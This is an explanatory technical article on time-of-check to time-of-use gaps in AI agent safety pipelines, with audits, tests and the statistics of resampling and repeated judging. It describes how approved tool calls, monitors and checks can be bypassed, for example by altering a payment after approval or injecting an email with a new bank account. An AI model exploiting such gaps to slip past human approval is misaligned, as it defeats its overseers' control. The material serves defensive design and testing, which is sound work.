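# Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Gaps in AI Safety Pipelines

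## What a gap between check and use is

In computer security, a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw occurs when a program checks something and then acts on the result, even though the thing has changed in the meantime. The idea comes from 1970s research on operating systems. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to AI systems, because many of their safeguards involve a check followed by an action. For example, a classifier passes a draft answer before it goes to the user, or a person approves a payment before software sends it.

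Here, a *check* is any step that judges an output, an action, a state or a model, such as a classifier, a second model, a fixed rule, a test or a human approval. The *use* is when the output reaches someone, the action takes effect or the model goes into service. A *check–use gap* is a place in a pipeline where the thing used can differ from the thing checked. The *window* is the time between the check and the use during which a relevant change can occur.

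### The file race

The textbook case comes from the Unix operating system. Some Unix programs run with the powers of the system administrator, *root*, whoever starts them. Such a program may have to write into a file of the user's, for instance a log of the user's session, and it must not let the user write into files that are off limits. Root can open anything, so a successful open proves nothing about the user's own rights. The program therefore makes a separate call first, access(), which reports whether the person who started it could write to the file without special powers:

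```
if (access("/tmp/X", W_OK) == 0)
    fd = open("/tmp/X", O_WRONLY);
```

Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, went through what happens when another process gets in between these two lines:

1. On access(), the operating system starts at the top of the file tree, looks up the directory "tmp", looks up "X" inside it, arrives at an ordinary file that the user may write to, and returns a yes.
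2. The attacker deletes /tmp/X and creates a link of the same name to /etc/passwd, the file that holds the system's accounts.
3. On open(), the operating system looks up "tmp" and "X" all over again. This time it arrives at the password file, and it opens that file because the program has root's powers.
4. The program writes the user's text into the password file.

Both calls worked as documented. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw in their session-logging code. A mail-delivery program had a similar flaw. It confirmed that a mailbox was a regular file, then, running as root, appended the message to whatever had that name a moment later.

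The flaw arose because the program checked a file but kept only its path name. The operating system looks up a path name afresh at every call, so anyone who can edit a directory along the path can change which file it leads to. A file descriptor, the number that open() returns, refers directly to the opened file, and no other process can redirect it. Bishop and Dilger used this difference to sort pairs of calls. The flaw is possible when both calls use a path name. It is not possible when both use a descriptor, or when the first call turns the name into the descriptor that the second one uses.

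They also split the flaw into two conditions, both of which must hold for it to be exploitable. The programming condition holds when an interval separates two operations and the second assumes that what the first established is still true. The environmental condition holds when someone untrusted can make that assumption false during the interval. The code above is dangerous in /tmp, where any user can create files, but harmless in a directory that only root can alter. Even if the path still leads to the same file, the file's contents may change, which matters whenever the program reads the file instead of overwriting it.

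The class was already two decades old by then. Bishop and Dilger traced it to two 1970s projects on operating-system security, which had classed it among timing and synchronization flaws. *Protection Errors in Operating Systems* (Carlstedt, 1978), an annotated bibliography, lists a study by Richard Bisbey, Gerald Popek and Carlstedt of variables whose value can change between two operations that assume it constant, and files it under "time-of-check-to-time-of-use error". The modern reference is MITRE's *CWE-367*, submitted in 2006 to a public catalogue of software weaknesses. According to the entry, people seldom report such flaws outside the file-link variety, although they are likely in code that attempts to be secure. Such code is prone to them because it contains checks.

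The classic remedies are short to state.

- Make check and use one *atomic* step, so that nothing can change between its parts. A program writing to a user's file can take on that user's rights before it calls open(), and the operating system then tests the permission as part of opening the file.
- Keep a stable handle: resolve the name once, then both check and use the file through the descriptor.
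- Take a lock before the check and hold it through the use. A lock taken after the check may protect a file that has already changed.

If none of these is possible, MITRE recommends shortening the window. This makes an attack harder to time, but MITRE notes that it will not fix the problem.

### What changes when the program is a language model

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published *Mind the Gap*, the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. They observed that the old defences assume deterministic code, fixed interfaces and a well-defined execution path. Agents lack all three because of how they work.

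A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the output is complete. An output produced this way is called a *sample*. Because the picks are random, the same prompt can produce different samples, and one may decline a request that another carries out.

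A model's *context* is the text it reads before it produces an output. It contains the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any stored memory, descriptions of the available tools and the results those tools have returned. The model's only other source of information is what training has left in its parameters. If the model read a file five steps ago, it has only the copy in its context, which does not change when someone later edits the file.

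A model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request such as "send this email to that address", and the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that does this in a loop, observing, planning a next step, and acting until the task is done. A browser agent, for example, receives a web page as structured text or a screenshot and chooses a click or keystroke, which the browser applies to the live page. The ability to act raises the stakes. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a tool-calling agent can do that a text-only model cannot: deploy a release, delete a file, leak a credential, or irreversibly spend a budget.

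Checks run between the steps of this loop. *guardscope* (2026) describes guardrail software that screens the model's input text, its output text, the execution of actions, or the agent's whole sequence of actions against a set of rules. A *monitor* is an automated check that runs while the system is working. Human approval usually comes just before a consequential action. The software pauses, displays the proposed tool call and waits for a response.

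In an example from *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, an agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, obtains a person's approval and deploys. The tests ran on one version of the code, and the person approved whatever the screen displayed. Suppose the deployment call refers to the release by its branch name, and a colleague adds a change to that branch while the approval is pending. The call then deploys code that nobody tested. Like the path name, the branch name can refer to something different by the time it is used, and here the gap lasts as long as the approval takes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without rereading the approval or the outside state.

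### The condition stated exactly

The neatest formal statement comes from work on browser agents. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, write $t_c$ for the time at which the agent captures the page it will reason about, $t_u$ for the time at which the browser applies the chosen action, and $s_c$ and $s_u$ for the state of the page at those two times. The window is the interval from $t_c$ up to $t_u$. For an action $a$ and a state $s$, $\mathrm{Bind}(a,s)$ is the concrete element or value that $a$ refers to in $s$. A vulnerability occurs when

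$$s_c \neq s_u \;\land\; \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_u).$$

In words, the page has changed, and the same action now refers to a different target. (The second condition implies the first, since an action has only one target in a given state, but including the first makes the cause explicit.) Many page changes are harmless. If a news ticker updates while the agent is deciding to press "Continue", the click still lands on that button. But if a banner pushes the button down, a click at the old screen coordinates lands on something else. The file race fits the same formula, with the file tree as the state and "open /tmp/X" as the action.

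Agents are exposed to this gap because the model takes seconds, sometimes longer, to choose its next step, and browsers give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page in the meantime. Jiang and colleagues regard the lack of an atomic operation as the root cause. They tested ten open-source agents and found the flaw to be widespread.

However, the formula doesn't cover everything a safety pipeline needs. Besides moving elements and refreshed values, Jiang and colleagues list a third kind of page change, expiring states, such as a one-time code that runs out. The target may then be the same box, but the action is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro gives a clearer case, in which someone withdraws approval for a deployment while the software, its destination and its specification stay the same. A check for changes to the resource passes, and the deployment goes ahead without permission.

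So the verdict is what has to survive, whether or not the target moves. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, take this route: they hold an action fixed and ask whether the standard that admitted it at check time would still admit it at use time. Their version can be widened to a whole pipeline. Let $x$ stand for everything the verdict depended on,

$$x = (\text{output},\ \text{world},\ \text{context},\ \text{model}),$$

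and let $V(x)$ be 1 if the check's standard is met and 0 if not. There is a check–use gap wherever $x_u$ can differ from $x_c$ in some respect that matters to $V$. The gap does damage when $V(x_c)=1$ and $V(x_u)=0$. Keeping these two apart saves a good deal of confusion, since much of what changes during a window is irrelevant; the title of a paper on guards for tool-using agents, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), makes the point by itself. A check can also be mistaken from the start, which is a separate problem and one that no amount of care about timing will cure.

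Each of the four components can depart from what the check covered.

The output changes when a pipeline checks a draft and then calls the model again for the final text. In this case, called *regeneration*, a new sample replaces the checked one, even though the world, the context and the model may all be unchanged. The browser formula assumes a single fixed action, so it doesn't cover regeneration. Santos-Grueiro's account does, because it allows a valid authorization to lose its force when the state changes, the proposed effect changes, or both. For example, an approval to update ticket 42 does not cover a request to update ticket 99, even if neither ticket has changed.

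The world changes in all the ways already described: files, prices, permissions, the layout of a page.

An agent's context changes because the agent keeps reading. An operator may have reviewed the instructions and tool descriptions on Monday, but by Wednesday the agent is also working from two days of notes, search results and, perhaps, a tool description that its supplier has since rewritten. Other changes never appear in the context. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes updates to a tool's code, which runs outside the context, so a monitor that reads only what the model reads cannot detect them.

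A gap arises when testers evaluate one version of a model and the service runs another. Software commonly calls a model by name, and if the provider can point that name at a newer version, the name is no more stable a reference than the file path /tmp/X. A monitor that is itself a language model may likewise have changed since someone measured how well it worked.

### Why no attacker is needed

A gap between check and use can cause a failure without an attacker, although the terms "race" and "exploit" suggest otherwise. The file case nearly always needs one, because the window is tiny and it is hard to imagine an accident that turns a log file into the password file. With agents, the windows are long and the surroundings change often. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes homepage. While the agent is deciding where to click on the loaded page, the site loads an advertisement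 over part of the target, as many sites do, and the click opens the advertiser's page. When a system regenerates an output after checking it, random sampling alone can change the result.

Lilienthal and Hong therefore define the flaw so that either an adversary or an ordinary external process can trigger it. They examined by hand 66 everyday tasks in banking, travel booking, workplace messaging and office work, each requiring at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, an early call read something that a later call assumed to be unchanged. The study counted opportunities rather than accidents, but the result means that the programming condition of 1996 holds in most multi-step office work that people might give an agent.

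Shraga and colleagues measured how often ordinary change overturns verdicts, with attackers excluded by design. They used five simulated systems that adjust themselves as they run, including a network of sensors and a dispatcher of computing jobs. A controller proposed actions, and a fixed rule, such as a ceiling on lost data packets, judged each action against the current state and again against the state eight simulator steps later. The verdict differed in 5.3% of cases in the least volatile system and 48.4% in the most volatile. Those figures count changes in both directions. The more dangerous change is from a correct approval to a wrong one, which happened to between 3.4% and 24.7% of approvals. Steps represent different lengths of time in different systems, so the rates do not rank the systems by danger. In one system, a step is a quarter of a second, so eight steps equal a two-second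 delay. In two of the five systems, nearly 48% of verdicts had already changed after a single step, so a faster check would have helped little there. This supports MITRE's warning about merely shortening the window.

### How little of the literature uses the name

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, July 2026) surveys 39 papers on the boundary between agents and the machines they run on, and sorts them into 17 categories. Two papers, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues, fall under time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU). The search was iterative and Rashidi doesn't claim it was complete, but "TOCTOU" was among the search terms, so the count is unlikely to be low because of a failure to look for such papers.

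The problem is much more common than its name. Rashidi links five of the 17 categories, some of them only in part, to a defect summed up as authorization "checked once and trusted forever". One of the five is work on the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents discover and call tools. In the attacks studied there, the agent's software checks a tool's description once, at discovery, and trusts the tool at every later call. This is a check–use gap, but the papers on these attacks and the papers on check–use gaps don't cite each other or use each other's terms. Rashidi suggests that a defence from one group, validating again immediately before use, might work in the other.

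Work has picked up since, and researchers now use more terms. Shraga and colleagues write of "verdict staleness", Santos-Grueiro of "temporal authority divergence", and Kan and colleagues of a "tool update gap". *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes another work on the same gap, called "Atomic Decision Boundaries". An engineer who searches only for "TOCTOU" will miss much of the relevant work.

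## Finding the gaps in a pipeline

Whatever name an engineer gives the flaw, the search for it runs the same way. An auditor lists every check in the pipeline and writes down five things about each:

1. What exactly the check judged, for instance a finished payment order, a draft of one or a summary on a screen.
2. The reference by which the pipeline later fetches that thing, which may be a stored copy, a record number, a file name or a model name.
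3. When the check gave its verdict.
4. When the use happens.
5. Who or what can change the thing between those two times. The pipeline's own software belongs on this list.

For an output, a good answer to the second question is enough to rule out a gap. If the pipeline stores the exact text that the check judged, where nothing can alter it, and later uses that copy, the output can't differ from what was checked. A bank balance or a permission can still change after the pipeline stores a copy, so whether there is a gap depends on the answer to the fifth question.

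The answers should come from code and logs. Design diagrams tend to show one box marked "payment" where the software handles a draft, a summary and a tool call. The agent isn't a safe source for the times either. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that agents, by default, assume their surroundings don't change and fail to account for the time that passes between messages. Some models also miscopy version numbers. In the experiments in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, the small model Phi-4-mini read a record's version number and then wrote a different one in 43.7% of its proposals. The software around the model therefore has to record both the times and the version numbers.

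Writing down when each check and use happens sometimes reveals a use that comes before its check. Rashidi lists such a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from a project before the user had accepted the dialog about trusting it.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. An invoice for €4,800 arrives by email from a printing firm, number 3107 in the company's supplier list.

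- **10:00:00** The model reads the email and drafts a payment: "supplier 3107, €4,800".
- **10:00:06** A second model call reviews the draft. It compares the amount with the invoice, compares the bank account on the invoice with the one in the supplier list, confirms that the invoice is unpaid, and passes the draft.
- **14:30:00** An employee reads a summary of the draft and approves it.
- **14:30:04** The software calls the model again to write the tool call in the format that the payment service requires.
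- **14:30:05** The payment service looks up the account of supplier 3107 and sends the money.

The reviewer and the employee are the obvious checks. A third is missing from the timeline because it happened long before, when somebody tested, say in March, how many bad drafts the reviewer model catches. Asking the five questions about all three checks reveals six gaps.

| What the check judged | Reference used later | Verdict to use | What can change in between |
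|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: the text of the draft | Record number of the draft | 4½ hours | Software that reruns the drafting step after an error; a colleague who edits the draft |
| Reviewer: the supplier's bank account | Supplier number | 4½ hours | Anyone who can edit the supplier list |
| Reviewer: the invoice is unpaid | Invoice number | 4½ hours | A clerk who pays it by hand; another agent; a retry after a time-out |
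| Reviewer: the email thread as it stood at 10:00 | The thread, including later messages | 4½ hours | Anyone who can send the agent an email |
| Employee: the summary on the screen | The conversation, from which the model writes the tool call | 5 seconds | The model, which produces a new sample |
| Tests in March: the reviewer model's error rate | Model name | Months | The provider, by pointing the name at a newer version |

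The employee's approval is probably the worst gap of the six, although it has the shortest window, because it can fail without anything going wrong outside the pipeline. The employee approved a summary before the tool call existed. If the model then writes 48,000 instead of 4,800, neither the reviewer nor the employee has seen that number. How often this happens depends on how well one sample predicts the next, but the pipeline as drawn has no step that would detect it.

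The email thread is easy to overlook. Suppose the reviewer finishes at 10:00, and at 13:00 the supplier, or somebody posing as the supplier, emails details of a new bank account. The call that formats the payment reads the whole thread, including the new message, and may add the new account to the order if the payment service accepts orders that specify one.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) offers a useful list to check the last column against. In the design it describes, an approval lapses if the target, value, revision, state, adapter or execution context changes. An adapter is the code that connects an agent to an outside service. The invoice table has no row for adapters but should have one. If the company installs a new version of its payment connector at noon, the employee's approval at 14:30 may rest on tests of the old version.

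Payment engineers knew much of this before agents existed. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security non-profit, breaks a payment into steps, from entering the data to executing the transaction, and requires software to enforce their order. It describes a bad implementation in which malware adds parameters to the authorisation request, so that the bank executes a different transaction from the one the user authorised. Its remedies are to void the authorisation whenever the data change and to verify, immediately before execution, that the user authorised this transaction. The invoice pipeline has no such final check. It also lets the approval stand when the data change, which happens even without malware because the model routinely rewrites the payment data after approval.

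Some faults that an audit finds are not gaps between check and use. If the summary on the employee's screen leaves out the bank account, the employee never judged the account at all. The fix is to show the account on the screen, because a faster pipeline would be no safer.

### Automating the search

The invoice pipeline has fixed steps, so one table covers it. An agent that plans its own steps may read and act in a different order on every task, and nobody can fill in a table each time. Lilienthal and Hong tried to automate the search for gaps. They built a test set, TOCTOU-Bench, from 66 office tasks, 56 of which they judged open to a gap, and measured three defences on it.

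The tasks come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which each task has a reference sequence of tool calls that solves it. Lilienthal and Hong started with its 97 tasks and dropped those about prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in what the agent reads) and those with a single tool call. They labelled each remaining task vulnerable or safe by reading the user's request alongside the reference sequence.

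The automatic detector, State Integrity Monitoring, has GPT-4o read only the descriptions of two tools, in the order an agent might call them, and label the pair as risky or harmless. Software turns the risky pairs into a finite-state automaton, which follows the agent's calls one by one. When a risky pair comes up, the automaton halts the call and alerts the user. The detector found 25% of the vulnerable tasks (about 14 of 56) on the reference sequences and 14% (about 8 of 55) on the sequences the agent planned for itself.

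The detector's scores for the area under the ROC curve, where guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector 1, were 0.62 and 0.57. Because it answers only yes or no, these scores imply almost no false alarms, though there were only ten or eleven safe tasks on which it could raise one. Its errors are therefore mostly missed gaps. Lilienthal and Hong attribute these to the tool descriptions, which leave out the user's request and the agent's plan. The instructions to GPT-4o may also contribute. It is told to flag a read followed by a write on the same or an overlapping resource, and to treat tools that operate on unrelated resources as harmless. If it followed these instructions literally, it would clear an agent that reads an invoice in a mailbox and then moves money out of a bank account, although the payment depends entirely on what the invoice said.

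A second defence rewrites the user's request before the agent plans anything. For example, "Check if file X exists. If it does, open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at the time of access. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the small effect to the tasks' explicit wording, which left the planner little choice. Rewording also can't remove the gap between reading and writing if the agent has a separate tool for each, because it must still call them one after the other.

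The third defence, tool fusing, replaces a risky pair of calls with a single tool that does both. In the workplace-messaging tasks, it cut the average time between the two calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 because the model no longer runs between them. Another program can still change the data in that time unless the service itself locks it, so Lilienthal and Hong's term "atomic execution" overstates the protection. MITRE's warning about shorter windows applies here too.

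The published logs show a bigger problem. In one task, the agent has to find the channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It lists the channels, reads the messages in four of them, and writes a reply for the channel called "random". The monitor then replaces the sending tool with a fused one that lists the channels again and sends the message. But the agent has already chosen the channel and the words from its earlier reading, and nothing in the log shows the new list affecting either. The 0.07 seconds is therefore counted from a listing that played no part in the decision, and the information behind the decision is as old as before.

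With all three defences on, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with Lilienthal and Hong's manual review, which found a gap in 55 of the agent's 66 plans (83%), and they don't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the 12% counts only the runs that the automatic detector flagged. A detector that finds 14% of 55 gaps flags about eight runs, and eight of 66 is 12%. If that is right, the defences reduced the number of flagged runs by three, but the detector misses six gaps in seven, and most of the gaps were present both before and after. The 12% is not a reliable estimate of how often agents have this flaw.

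Nobody altered an inbox or account while the agent was working, so the benchmark does not measure how often such changes cause an agent to act wrongly. The main model, GPT-4o, also dates from 2024.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models by changing information while an agent was partway through a task. In a simulated clinic portal, the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it but before the agent booked. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 tasks when the confirmation step displayed nothing extra, in 2 of 16 when it displayed a reminder with a link to the original page, and in 15 of 16 when it displayed the current location. In a second simulation, an insurance policy's limit changed before the agent worked out how much of a claim to approve. Opus 5 checked the policy again unprompted and got all ten claims right. Claude Sonnet 5 got one of ten right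 without help and nine of ten when the approval step displayed the current policy, though that gain isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Opus 5's unaided results differed so much between the two simulations that knowing which model a pipeline runs on is not enough to tell whether it will catch a change.

### Changing things on purpose

What remains is to try it. In a test environment, with a dummy payment service that only records the orders it receives, a tester pauses the pipeline between a check and its use, changes one thing and lets the pipeline continue. Each row of the audit table supplies at least one test:

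- **Payload.** After the employee approves, change €4,800 to €48,000 in the tool call.
- **State.** After the reviewer passes the draft, replace the bank account in the supplier list, or mark the invoice as paid.
- **Context.** Before the formatting call, add an email to the thread that announces a new account.

The pipeline passes if it refuses, or if it repeats the check on the new version. It fails if the dummy service receives the order.

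Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, ran payload tests on frameworks for building agents. They replaced the model with a stub, so that random sampling couldn't affect the results, and tried to change the call after its approval. Of the eight approval mechanisms where they could measure this, three stopped the altered call, four let it through, and one stopped a party who could resume the paused run but not a party who could write to the stored session. Both kinds of access are worth testing, since different people often have them. They also repeated one probe on newer releases of a framework with a publicly known flaw, and it still worked on the latest one, which was beyond the range of versions listed in the original report. So these tests belong in the suite that a team reruns after every upgrade.

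The tester has to force a change inside the window rather than wait for one to happen there. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* tested a program that reads a database record, checks it and then writes in separate steps. When the testers forced a change between the check and the write, the program made an unsafe write in 45.5% of trials, which was every trial with a harmful change. When other programs altered records at random moments, the rate never rose above 0.2%, even with sixteen of them running, so a team that relied on load testing alone would have thought its pipeline nearly safe.

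The same experiments paired each harmful change with a harmless one, and the invoice tests should too, changing the supplier's bank account in one run and the supplier's phone number in the next. Otherwise a pipeline that refuses everything would get a perfect score. One guard in the study blocked the write after any change, so it stopped every harmful change in the main set but also every harmless one. Tests should also change data outside the record that a guard reads. When a shared quota ran out just before a job was given more workers, all three types of guard let the action through, because the quota was in another table. The equivalent for invoices is a department budget that other payments have used up since the morning.

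A refusal shows that a check works only if that check caused it. If the tester changes the amount but leaves the old checksum on the message, the outermost layer rejects the message as damaged and the check on the amount never runs. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore doesn't count changes that only corrupt an outer hash towards its test coverage. *AID-Guard* (2026) found that each of 13 deliberate changes was caught by the step responsible for catching it, and that none produced an unauthorised effect. That result covers only the routes on the system's declared list. If the invoice company also pays some suppliers through an unlisted nightly file upload, the tests don't cover it.

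Duplicate payments need a different test, one that sends many requests at the same moment using a single approval. *From Intent to Execution Grant* reports this test on its own sample money-transfer program. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts went through.

The test itself can be faulty. Kadu and colleagues point out that an agent may seem to miss a change that never happened, or that happened before the agent had seen the old value. Before running any agent, they check that the change happens once, after the application has served the old value, and affects nothing else. They also check that the task still has a solution and that the grader can distinguish correct results from incorrect ones. They log separately that the application served a page and that the model received it. Even so, their grading caught 25 of 39 records that others had supplied to challenge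 it, compared with 4 for simple log checks.

A test can also pass by luck. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same injected fault can end the same way even though the agent had different information, because a later tool call may have revealed the true value in one of them. If the invoice agent happens to reopen the supplier list and notices the new account, the payment is right this time, but the pipeline hasn't refused anything. The trace therefore has to record what the agent read after the change. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench for this, which sits between an agent and its tools, records the calls and alters the responses. Averaged across five agent set-ups, scores were at least 8.6 out of 10 for each fault in how a tool ran, and between 4.2 and 5.2 for each fault in the quality of its data. The workbench suits context tests because it changes responses but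 not the underlying records, while state tests need access to the test database.

In live operation, nobody can edit supplier records as a test, but the software can count how often data change between check and use. A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. When a check gives its verdict, the software computes separate digests of the payment order, the records the check relied on and the context, and logs them with the time and the exact model version. It does the same immediately before the use and counts the runs in which the digests differ. Separate digests show which of the three changed. Before computing them, the software must put the draft and the tool call in the same form, with the same fields in the same order and amounts written the same way, or every run will count as a mismatch. The context will almost certainly differ because the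 agent keeps reading, so the log should also keep the added text.

OWASP treats any attempt to modify a transaction after the user has entered it as an attack to investigate. When a model writes the transaction, a mismatch between the checked version and a later one may only mean that the model was sampled again and reworded the payment reference. Counting mismatches is therefore less useful than rerunning the check on the later versions and counting how many approved transactions it would now refuse.

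A count of zero is reassuring only about the data that went into the digests. In the invoice pipeline, for example, the digest of "supplier 3107, €4,800" stays the same when someone edits the supplier's bank account. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) covers approvals where a file's digest stays the same while the files it refers to change, and it extends the approval to those files.

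## What a check on one sample says about the next

In the invoice pipeline, the employee approves a summary and the model then writes new text. The approval's usefulness depends on how well one sample predicts the next. By basic probability, a passed check is weak evidence about the next sample, while a failed check is strong evidence.

### Using the checked sample or a fresh one

Let $p$ be the probability that a sample is unsafe, meaning that it contains whatever the check exists to stop. Let $t$ be the share of unsafe samples that the check catches, and $f$ the share of safe samples that it wrongly rejects. A sample can pass in two ways. Either it is unsafe and the check misses it, which has probability $p(1-t)$, or it is safe and the check accepts it, which has probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. The risk that remains after a pass is the first of these as a share of both:

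$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

If $p=2\%$ of drafts are unsafe, and the check catches $t=90\%$ of those and wrongly rejects $f=5\%$ of safe drafts, then 200 of every 10,000 drafts are unsafe and the check misses 20 of them. It accepts 9,310 of the 9,800 safe drafts. In total, 9,330 drafts pass, and 0.21% of them are unsafe.

Now suppose the pipeline discards each passing draft and calls the model again. The user receives a new, unchecked sample, which is unsafe with probability 2%. After the same 9,330 passes, about 187 unsafe outputs reach users instead of 20. The check's only effect is to reject 670 requests. A better check wouldn't help, because $t$ has no effect on an unchecked sample.

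### When some prompts are riskier than others

That calculation assumes that every prompt has the same $p$. In practice $p$ varies between prompts, so a pass gives some information about the next sample by making it slightly more likely that the prompt is harmless.

Suppose that 90% of prompts have a $p=0.1\%$ chance of producing an unsafe sample, 10% have $p=20\%$, and nobody can tell which are which. The average risk is 2.09%. Suppose also that the check rejects every unsafe sample and passes every safe one. A low-risk prompt then passes 99.9% of the time, but a risky prompt still passes 80% of the time, so one pass lowers the probability that the prompt is risky only from 10% to 8.2%. The sample that passed is certain to be safe, but the risk of the next sample from the same prompt falls only from 2.09% to 1.73%.

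For any mix of prompts, if $\mu$ is the average of $p$ and $\sigma^2$ its variance from prompt to prompt, the next sample's risk after a pass under a perfect check is

$$\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

If every prompt has the same risk, the variance is zero and a pass does not change the risk for the next sample. At the opposite extreme, each prompt is either always safe or always unsafe, so the variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, the formula gives zero, and one pass shows that the prompt is always safe. Much of the evidence below concerns where real models fall between these extremes.

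A failed check is far more informative than a passed one. In the example, a rejected draft raises the probability that the prompt is risky from 10% to 96%, and it raises the next sample's risk to 19%. A pipeline that resamples after a rejection therefore does most of its resampling on risky prompts.

### What many clean samples buy

A team can learn more about a prompt by sampling it many times. In the same example, ten clean samples in a row lower the next sample's risk to 0.34%, and twenty lower it to 0.13%. Calculating these figures requires knowing the mix of prompts in advance. Without that knowledge, a team can still put an upper bound on $p$.

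If each sample is unsafe with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% confidence bound:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A run of 300 clean samples bounds $p$, the probability of an unsafe answer, at about 1%, because such a run would occur less than 5% of the time if $p$ were higher. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean samples, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. With a 1% bound, a service that answers the same kind of prompt 100,000 times a day could still produce 1,000 unsafe answers in that time.

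The bound assumes that the samples are independent, that the prompt, context, model and settings stay the same in use, and that the check catches every unsafe sample. If the check catches only 90% of unsafe samples, the 1% bound becomes 1.1%. But if it never recognises some type of unsafe output, no number of clean samples can bound the rate of that type.

It also matters whether the 300 samples come from one prompt or from 300. One sample from each of 300 prompts bounds the average failure rate over the population of prompts they came from, and an average of 2% can include prompts that fail 20% of the time. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran about 225 safety prompts through four models, three times each. On average 14.4% of the answers failed, yet 82% of the prompt-model pairs had no failures. If every pair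 had had the same 14.4% chance of failing, only about 63% would have had none, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. When Broadwater took more samples per prompt, the estimated failure rates mostly settled only after 20 to 50 samples.

Some oversight designs draw extra samples of an action. These samples are evidence of what the model tends to do, but they are evidence about the executed action only if the check judged that action too.

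### Retrying until something passes

Many pipelines respond to a rejected draft by asking for another. For example, a pipeline might use the earlier check, with $t=90\%$ and $f=5\%$, on a prompt with $p=90\%$, perhaps a request for something the model should refuse but usually doesn't.

If the pipeline blocks the request after one rejection, an unsafe output gets out only when the first draft is unsafe and the check misses it. That happens 9% of the time. If the pipeline keeps drawing until a draft passes, it always releases something, and the probability that this is unsafe comes from the first formula:

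$$\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.95}=\frac{0.09}{0.185}\approx49\%$$

It takes 5.4 drafts on average to get one that passes the check. With a limit of three drafts, the system still releases an unsafe output 22% of the time, because each new draft is another chance for an unsafe one to pass. There is no check–use gap, since the user receives the draft that passed.

A team that tests retries on ordinary traffic will see almost no difference from blocking, because nearly all the added risk falls on prompts that are rare in that traffic. On a prompt with $p=2\%$, for example, blocking releases an unsafe output 0.20% of the time and unlimited retries 0.21%. Since a rejection is strong evidence about the prompt, a run of rejections is a good reason to stop retrying and send the request to a person.

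### Asking the same judge again

Another possible remedy is to run the check several times on the same draft, for example by having a language model judge it three times and blocking it if any verdict is a rejection. A judge that catches 90% of unsafe drafts in a single run would then pass only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, of them if its misses were independent across runs.

Repeated verdicts from one judge on the same draft are not independent, because the judge has the same training and instructions every time. If the wording of an unsafe draft leads the judge to classify it as harmless, the judge will probably do so again. Averaging the verdicts removes only the part of the error that comes from random sampling.

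Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the same model decide several times which of two answers was better and computed the correlation $\rho$ between its errors, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always right or wrong together. On one test set, $\rho$ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for judges from the company MiniMax. Predictions of majority-vote accuracy on that test set were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independence and 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation.

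The second kind of prediction gives each item its own probability of error, drawn from a beta distribution. If we apply this model to the judge of unsafe drafts above, all three verdicts miss 6.1% of unsafe drafts with $\rho=0.7$ and 9.3% with $\rho=0.95$, which is barely better than the 10% for a single verdict. These figures are illustrations, because Yang and colleagues measured preferences between answers, not safety verdicts. But the correlation would have to be much lower for three verdicts to get close to 0.1%.

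Using different models as judges helps somewhat. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.21 between pairs of judges in a panel of ten. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

which gives 3.5 for this panel, the same figure that Hossain and colleagues report. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.21 even a hundred judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a panel of nine judges from seven model families at between 2.0 and 2.5 votes.

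Correlated errors also make retries more dangerous. If the judge misses every unsafe draft of one type, a pipeline that keeps sampling new drafts will eventually produce one of that type and release it.

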